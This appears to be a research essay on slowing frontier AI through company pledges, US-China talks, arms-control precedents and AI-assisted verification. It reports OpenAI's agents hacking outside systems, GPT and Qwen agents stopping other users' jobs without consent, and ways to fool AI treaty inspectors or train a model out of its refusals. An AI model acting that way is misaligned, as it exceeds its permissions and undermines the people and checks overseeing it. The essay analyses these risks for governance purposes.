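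### What companies have promised so far

The promises companies have actually made are much weaker. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (again in the loose official sense of the term). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

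*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that the Accord describes. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

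Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the six companies already followed several of the Accord's recommendations, so keeping their promise to follow those required little change.

The board committee could matter more. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. A committee that heard directly from the safety staff might have acted on such warnings, depending on how independent its members were.

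The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call promises shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) pointed out that it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that signed could therefore decide that testing was not appropriate for a particular model and still claim to have kept its promise.

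Earlier promises give some evidence of whether companies would keep an agreement. Starting in July 2023, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe, so the scores measure what outsiders could confirm, which is also what a rival would need to know before relying on the promise.

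The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By 2025, 20 companies had signed up, and METR counted published policies from 12 of them. Publishing a policy was the easiest part of the commitment to check. The promise to hold back a model that is too risky is harder to check because it depends on thresholds that each company chooses for itself.

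### Outsiders inside the companies

An evaluator embedded in a company could check whether it keeps such promises. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had only six days at OpenAI, but an evaluator who works at a company all year can follow up on a suspicious answer or notice that a team has stopped running a test.

Banking provides a precedent, since American regulators station examiners full time inside the largest banks. These examiners can demand records and order changes, but those at JPMorgan Chase did not prevent traders in London from building up positions that lost the bank about $6 billion in 2012. A large organisation can hide a problem even from examiners on site, sometimes without meaning to.

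AI evaluators start with weaker powers than bank examiners. Anthropic gives its embedded evaluators access voluntarily, and a company can withdraw access unless a law requires it. The evaluators also cannot order the company to stop a training run. They may grow too friendly with the people they watch, or hope to work for the company later. They will also have far too much to read, so they will be tempted to rely on the company's own models, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

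Evaluators who work with several companies could help them collude by telling one when another plans to release its next model. They could avoid this by reporting only whether each company has kept a stated promise, which is most of what its rivals need to know.

### Promises that depend on what others do

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This kind of promise suits an assurance game, because a company that makes it gives up little if nobody else joins and doesn't have to trust its rivals without verification. But the word "expect" makes the statement closer to a forecast than a commitment. Several companies could also sincerely make the same offer and all keep racing, each waiting for the others to go first.

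Anthropic itself said that a credible pause would need terms that were still missing, namely what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI's 2018 Charter left similar details open. It promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the Charter does not define which projects qualify or say how anyone would calculate those odds. OpenAI could therefore ignore almost any rival's claim without clearly breaking its promise.

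Shorter commitments are easier to believe. Suppose several companies agree to pause for 12 weeks and one cheats from the first day. If nobody checks until the end, the cheater gains 12 weeks on the others. If evaluators check every two weeks and the other companies resume as soon as the evaluators find a violation, the cheater gains about two weeks. In the earlier example of two developers, slightly reducing the disadvantage of pacing alone greatly lowered the confidence each needed in the other. Frequent checks could have a similar effect, but they would not help if the evaluators missed the cheating or if two weeks were enough for a decisive breakthrough.

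Companies could solve the problem of who goes first by leaving signed commitments with a third party. Each commitment would take effect only when, for example, the five leading developers had all signed, so no company would have to pause alone. However, this would turn separate offers into an agreement among competitors, with the legal risk that involves. Even a public offer carries some risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, of using a call with financial analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. An offer to slow down for safety is very different, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a chief executive not to make it too specific until Congress or the antitrust agencies had said such offers were allowed.

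## Whether the United States and China would sign an agreement and stay in it

Neither an American law nor an agreement among American companies would bind developers in China, so nearly every plan for slowing AI worldwide eventually needs the Chinese government's cooperation. So far the two governments have agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has offered to limit what its developers may build.

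### What the two governments have agreed

An earlier attempt at talks failed. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

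Trump and Xi agreed to try again at an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' written accounts side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text still uses "AI".

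The White House did not define an "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that nobody had said what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts only for threats to national security, and without a definition, officials might have decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not one. They also could not have warned China before July 20, when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

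Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, soon wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition.

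The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Subject | Evidence that they agreed |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI's risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September |
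| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's position in China's written account, November |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, November |

China's written account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI. Bessent's wording varied from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires automatically would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even the strictest version would not restrict training or research.

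The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably be the main subject.

### What China wants

Chinese officials usually mention development and safety together. In May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China and the United States should promote the development of AI and improve its governance. In Washington Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good. Roytburg observed that such language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party, even as Trump claims that China shares his wish to leave AI alone.

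Tsinghua CISS, the centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes some interests that the United States and China share. It warns that one country could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for a deliberate attack, and that AI could give small groups biological capabilities that once only advanced state laboratories had. The centre's deputy director argues for practical cooperation alongside competition (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). An incident channel would help with the first risk, and addressing either risk would not require China to slow its developers down.

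China also wants better access to technology. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Chen, a Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times, said that the United States would never compromise on this and wanted global rules that would keep other nations permanently behind. He predicted that American efforts to contain China would become more obvious after the November elections. Thirteen days after the vote, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips. That fits his prediction, but spying allegations around the chipmaker Nvidia could also explain the move.

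An AI agreement would also depend on the wider relationship between the two countries. Both governments say they want "strategic stability", but for China this includes keeping competition within "proper limits", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Xi raised Taiwan at the same Shenzhen meeting where AI came up. China treated the 2024 AI talks partly as a way to steady relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while American officials concentrated on managing security risks. A dispute over another issue could therefore end cooperation on AI.

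None of these statements shows how bad Chinese leaders think a loss of control over AI would be. In the earlier example of two developers, an agreement needed penalties, trustworthy information or nothing at all, depending on how bad the developers thought that loss would be. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with all three cases.

### Whether the United States can afford restraint

Supporters of a national lead worry that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argued that Americans should worry less about this lead in models because the United States has a bigger lead in AI compute, with about nine times as much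 as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar figure of ten times.

Parrack first questions how much time racing saves. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose very little time. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. If security doesn't improve, China could copy the models and erase much of the American lead overnight.

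The argument centers on research speed. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. By Parrack's estimate, also used in the compute cap calculation, this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' AI is equally capable. If the Chinese company devoted all its compute to research, the American company could match it with about 29% (1/3.5) of its own. With 57%, the American company would have twice its rival's research compute and, by the same estimate, work about 40% faster. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

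A country with more compute can also run more copies of its finished models. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China has 0.5 units left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies stayed divided. If four American companies split the American total equally, each would still have 2.25 times as much compute as all of China and, by the same estimate, would do research about 1.5 times as fast. Pooling would reduce the American advantage a good deal but not remove it.

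Export controls might also fail while American companies are slowing down, which is a bigger problem because the whole argument depends on the nine-to-one ratio. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces fewer usable chips, with worse performance, and that catching up would take many years. But it also predicts that China will keep obtaining some chips by smuggling, so the ratio depends partly on how well the United States enforces its own rules.

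Finally, the United States might fall behind by accident, for example if a Chinese company secretly found a much better method. American companies under a compute cap could quickly return their chips to research, but that would not help if the method gave China a decisive advantage before anyone noticed.

How much restraint the United States can exercise without losing its lead also depends on how strict the limit is. Under the 15% cap that the AI Futures Project modelled, an American company would have about half the research compute of a Chinese rival that used all of its compute, and would work at roughly 72% of the rival's speed. A seven-month lead would then last about two years (7 ÷ 0.28 = 25 months), assuming that the rival learned nothing from American models.

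That last assumption is doubtful. If American companies have been doing research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown by almost a year every year, yet Chinese developers are still only months behind. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models, and following is usually easier than leading. Parrack might plausibly reply that compute matters more now that AI does more of the research, but the American lead has not yet grown enough to confirm this.

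*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), argued for a large lead on the grounds that every month would matter for safety, since the most dangerous situation is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution. This is a good reason to want a lead, but a lead makes AI safer only if the country that has it is willing to give up some of it. Parrack's proposal is one way to do that.

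### Export controls as leverage and as a source of distrust

Access to advanced chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for accepting limits. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips first. It thinks China is most likely to engage on safety if the United States protects its compute advantage, as it does in Anthropic's more hopeful scenario for 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the controls whether or not they led to an agreement.

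It is uncertain whether a weaker China would be more willing to stop. It might accept an outcome in which neither side won because it expected to lose otherwise. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the weaker state was harder to persuade to pause. A US lead might therefore make China willing to negotiate but still reluctant to sign.

The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the best that China can buy with a licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted access to chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. If so, the offer of American chips is already less attractive than it was. But Bessent also thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, in which case the offer should remain attractive for some time.

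Chip controls give the United States bargaining power only if China believes that its behaviour could change them. If Chinese officials agree with Chen that the controls will stay whatever China does, they have no reason to accept limits in exchange for chips. American officials worry that China would keep any chips sold as a reward if the agreement collapsed. The United States could instead rent China computing power in monitored data centres abroad and cut off access after a violation, but China might not want to depend on a service that its rival could switch off.

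China can also put economic pressure on the United States. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, which reduced supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. Either country could use trade restrictions to punish the other for breaking an AI agreement. But both also use them in ordinary trade disputes, so a new restriction would not clearly be a response to an alleged violation.

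### What arms control shows

Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous weapons before, and their treaties ended in very different ways:

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice needed to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | 2 years | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
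| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with a possible 5-year extension | 6 months | Expired in 2009, and New START followed |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with a possible 5-year extension | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

Finke considers START perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. They exchanged detailed data about their missiles, inspected each other's bases at short notice and posted monitors outside missile factories. Either country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject put that country's supreme interests at risk.

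START is good evidence that hostile governments will admit foreign inspectors for years when both benefit, but weaker evidence that they would do so for AI. Missiles are large, governments already owned all of them, and a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance of power, whereas a hidden AI project might change it completely. The six months' notice START required for withdrawal was short compared with the time it takes to build up a nuclear force, but it is almost as long as the American lead in AI.

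The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, is the usual example of a treaty that failed to stop cheating. After joining, the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later said he had assumed that the Americans were doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

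The Soviet biological weapons program is a strong argument against an AI agreement that relies on trust. The Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades and continued even after a fatal accident. Alibek's account also suggests that some people cheat because they wrongly believe the other side is cheating, and inspections could help prevent that mistake. The case is much weaker evidence about how an agreement with inspectors would work. Large training runs should be easier to find than germs, though research into better training methods is closer to biological weapons work in how hard it is to detect.

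Countries can also leave a treaty openly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty resembled a limit on AI because it stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from developing some future defences as well as restricting those they had. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw, saying that the treaty kept it from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states and that relations with Russia had changed. It had the better technology and no longer thought the treaty was worth keeping. American leaders could reach the same conclusion about an AI agreement if they became confident that they could win the race to advanced AI safely.

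The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, and Japanese leaders came to resent the ratio. If an AI agreement capped the share of its own compute that each country could use for capability research, the United States could keep about nine times as much research compute as China. If the agreement put the same ceiling on every training run, as Plan S does, it would treat the two countries equally, but the United States would give up more.

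### Incentives, penalties and countries that stay out

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a treaty, and each can veto punishment by the UN Security Council. Finke therefore assumes that neither country would face much material pressure to comply, and that each would do so mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation matters most to a country that still expects to gain from trading with others, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would expect this.

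Some researchers have suggested a stronger arrangement, in which each country would hold a digital key to the other's AI infrastructure. The chips could do restricted work only while both countries supplied their keys, so either could halt that work by withholding its own. This would deter cheating without sanctions or missiles. It would also let either country disrupt the other's economy during an unrelated dispute, unless the keys controlled only frontier training.

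Without keys, the simplest penalty would be for the other side to stop complying too. China would have good reason to fear this if American companies kept their chips, because those companies could resume with nine times as much compute. The United States would have less to fear from China doing the same. China might therefore want further guarantees, such as chip deliveries spread over the life of the agreement, so that in any year both countries would lose something by leaving.

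The parties would also need a way to handle smaller violations. Russia suspended New START after accusing the United States of breaking it. START had a joint commission in which the two sides could raise complaints privately. An AI agreement could use a similar commission to determine whether a problem was a broken sensor or a secret data centre before either side announced that the agreement was over.

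A country outside the agreement could also lead signatories to leave it. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO sign, while another state with a much smaller but still significant ability to develop frontier AI stays out. The signatories would press it to join. If it refused and then obtained enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit, the signatories might want to leave to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so Finke recommends letting a signatory withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event.

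That is a short warning, because a departing superpower would already have its data centres and could start a forbidden training run as soon as its withdrawal took effect. The notice would be much more useful if inspectors stayed and the treaty's limits applied in full until the last day. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Good control of chip exports could bring that about, so cooperation on chips would make the agreement harder to leave as well as easier to check.

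A right to withdraw can also cause disputes about whether a country has used it properly. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United States and others do not recognise the withdrawal and regard North Korea as violating the treaty.

### How the limits would end

Negotiators would have to decide in advance how the limits could end, since few governments would give up advanced AI for good. Finke's survey found no arms-control or environmental treaty that says which conditions would show that it had done its job and could end. Finke then compared seven approaches by how well they would track the danger, how easy they would be to check, how much freedom they would leave governments and how much precedent they have:

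| What would relax or end the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing set in advance | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
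| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body would write later | Unknown | Unknown | High | Medium |

An end date is easy to check but has no connection with whether AI has become safe. Progress on safety is a much better reason to lift a limit, but the parties would need a test that companies could not pass too easily. In one experiment that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties to an agreement had relied on the first result, they would have lifted the limit too soon.

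Other conditions for lifting the limits could be manipulated. If lifting them required an absence of incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. If it required a particular country to join a global project, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out. A council of experts might avoid both problems, but its members and the governments could disagree about which risks mattered most.

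Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A serious weakness of this plan is that the limits would lapse if the parties could agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, even though they had not agreed that going further was safe. Keeping the limits until everyone agreed to lift them would let one country block progress indefinitely. Negotiators could compromise by keeping the limits for a fixed extra period while requiring both the United States and China to support any increase in them, but a country that expected to benefit from the expiry might refuse to sign.

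The date the limits end could also become more dangerous as it approached, because companies might collect chips and prepare large training runs for it. If the stock of chips doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many after five years. If researchers also kept improving their methods at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, each calculation would be 243 times as effective. A company could then start a training run with nearly 8,000 times the effective compute of a run of the same length from before the agreement. Models trained under the limits would already have used some of the better methods, but the sudden increase in compute could still produce a dangerous jump in capabilities.

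The parties could slow the build-up by limiting chip production, as Plan S allows, or by keeping new chips in monitored data centres after the main limits ended. They could also raise the training limit in steps, as Finke suggests, and test the resulting models before each increase. That would work only if the agreement still bound both countries during the steps, so the inspection rules would have to outlast the limits.

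## What part AI systems could play in agreements and decisions

In the agreements described so far, diplomats negotiate the terms, inspectors check compliance and officials decide when to relax the limits. AI systems could do some of this work, and might do parts of it better. For example, an AI inspector could read a company's secret code and then have its memory wiped. But people want these agreements because they do not fully trust advanced AI, so whether each use is acceptable depends on what they would have to trust.

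*Cooperative AI* is research on how AI systems can help people, organisations and other AI systems cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, organised the field around four abilities, each of which could matter in negotiations over AI:

- *Understanding* what others believe, want and can do. A model could estimate which compute caps a rival's developers might accept.
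- *Communication*, including ways to overcome mistrust. A model could compare the English and Chinese texts of an agreement and point out where they differ.
- *Commitment*, which makes it harder to go back on a promise. Software could enforce a waiting period in one company's data centre for as long as its rivals did the same.
- *Institutions*, from informal norms to legal systems. A treaty organisation could use AI to sort thousands of sensor alarms before people looked at them.

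Dafoe and colleagues also warned that these abilities have harmful uses. A group that cooperates well can shut others out, and people can use some of the same skills to coerce them.

### Mediation

The best-known AI mediator is the "Habermas Machine", built at Google DeepMind. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 British residents, mostly in groups of about five:

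1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The group ranks the best drafts, and each person privately criticises the winner.
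5. The system writes new drafts that respond to the criticisms, and the group votes again.

In 75 groups, one member competed against the machine as a mediator and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, so this does not show that the machine would outperform a professional diplomat.

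The discussions also brought people's opinions closer together. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Opinions did not converge when people read one another's views without a mediator. But they also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due more to consulting each person privately than to the AI.

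The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority views. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their views received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in those written after the criticisms. In a later online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. They did not shift on Brexit, and that result may be the best guide to a dispute between governments with entrenched positions. Participants also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, unlike a government that signs a treaty.

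A mediator can also look for trades. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people play sellers in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI playing the buyer. Compared with novice human mediators, AI mediators reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs, though the evidence that they produced better deals was only marginally significant. Suggesting trade-offs could also help if China cared most about access to chips and the United States cared most about inspections.

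*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes dialogues among around 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. A language model turned their points of agreement into statements, which human experts reviewed before a final vote. The statements, which included demands to world leaders, won at least 84% agreement. But the participants already worked for peace, so the result is stronger evidence that AI can help draft agreements than that it can reconcile hostile governments.

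Negotiators who used such a mediator would have to trust it with the concessions they would privately accept, and trust its predictions of what each side wants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that anyone can see and change the rule for counting the simulated votes, but the models that predict those votes are much harder to understand. The simplest protection is to leave negotiators free to reject any text the mediator proposes.

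Even then, a text that everyone accepts may leave disagreements unresolved. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. In a treaty negotiation, a mediator that sought approval above all might produce another phrase like "human control", which both governments can endorse while meaning different things. The public may also distrust the process. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it.

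### An inspector that answers only yes or no

An AI system could also check a company's compliance without revealing the company's secrets. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely. The two sides agree on a model, the exact question, the data the model may read and the permitted answers. The model examines the company's code and databases, outputs only "YES" or "NO", and keeps no memory of what it read.

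Zero-knowledge proofs can do something similar with much stronger guarantees, but only for questions stated in exact mathematical terms. An AI inspector could handle vaguer questions, such as whether a project counts as capability research, a term Larsen and Dean could not define precisely. The parties would then have to rely on the model's judgement.

They would also have to limit the number of questions, because a regulator who could ask unlimited questions could slowly extract a company's training methods. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576).

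Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype of such a system. It relies on confidential computing, in which the chip signs a statement about its software. The statement includes a new random number chosen each time by the person checking, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. Duddu and He found that the model could still reveal secrets in its answers, so they trained it to resist doing so and added a filter that checks each answer before release.

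Everyone who uses the prototype must trust the company that made the chip, which rival governments may be unwilling to do. Duddu and He also left out *side-channel attacks*, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

The model must also be competent. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now a very old model, to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. A model that made the same errors when checking compliance would fail to clear 86% of compliant companies. Newer models should do far better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was more reliable at writing code to check the solutions, which suggests using ordinary software to check exact rules and AI judgement for the rest.

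Cheating is harder to prevent. If both sides can examine the inspector model, a dishonest company can practise on its own copy until it can disguise a violation. If they cannot examine it, neither side can rule out a hidden bias in it. The two sides could reduce these risks by choosing at random from several approved models just before each inspection and having people recheck some of the results. People would also have to check that the company had handed over all its records.

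A neutral AI inspector would be unusual in a treaty between two countries. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* analyses a dataset in which the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other under 58 of 61 verification arrangements. The United States and China might prefer to each send their own AI inspector, with the same restrictions on what either could report.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate a treaty, as a further safeguard. This could make up for the loss of potential whistleblowers if AI replaced the human experts in secret projects. The report describes this as probably feasible for the systems of its time after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government that had a model's weights could also try to train the model to stop refusing.

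### Promises between programs that can read each other

In the earlier example with L = 10, both developers raced because each could gain by breaking a promise to pace. Suppose each instead hands its decision to a short program that can read the other developer's program before acting. Developer A submits a program that paces if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise.

If B submits the same rule, both pace and get 4.25 each. If B submits any other program, A's program races, and B gets 0.5 by racing or −1.2 by pacing. Neither developer can do better by changing its program alone, so restraint is stable without a fine or a second round. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

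The rule is fragile, because a single extra space in B's program would start a race. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more robust version. With a small probability, such as 5%, the program paces without simulating its rival. Otherwise it simulates the rival's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs always pace, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that paces without simulating its rival, and all the others copy it. A program that always raced against this rule would get 0.05 × 5.2 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.74, which is far below 4.25.

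For this to work with real developers, each side must know that the program it reads is the one that will run, and that the program controls the chips. A company's commitment means very little if the company can switch the program off or has a second data centre that the program doesn't control. The program must also be simple enough to understand. A large language model would not qualify, since nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave in every situation. A small program that controlled access to the chips might qualify. For example, it could keep a new model out of AI research for 60 days if rivals' programs did the same.

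Automatic promises could also fail quickly. If a broken sensor made one program report a violation, both sides might resume racing before anyone had checked the report. A delay for human review would reduce this danger, but it would give a side that really was cheating more time.

### How well agents cooperate now

Capable agents do not reliably cooperate when they act for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce. In some runs a single agent served everyone. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. These were the results for Claude Opus 5:

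| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for software changes | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | Clear priorities and dropping the last change (97%) |
| A full clinic calendar | 84.3% success | 70.5% | Stricter instructions for booking urgent patients (95.3%) |
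| A group order or booking | Met one user's particular request about twice as often | About half as often | Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages |

Many failures came from poor organisation. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the purchasing agent, but it read the request in time in only 47–67% of runs. Some agents behaved more aggressively: GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

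The fixes are encouraging, but some would be hard to apply between states. A lead agent with authority over both American and Chinese systems would raise the question of who controls it, which also makes a shared institution difficult to set up.

Agents can also fail when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coding agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases while staying under a cost limit that made this impossible. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a program built by one agent. On a task about recommending news articles, the same model's safety score fell by only 3 points, so a good result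 on one task does not guarantee the same on another.

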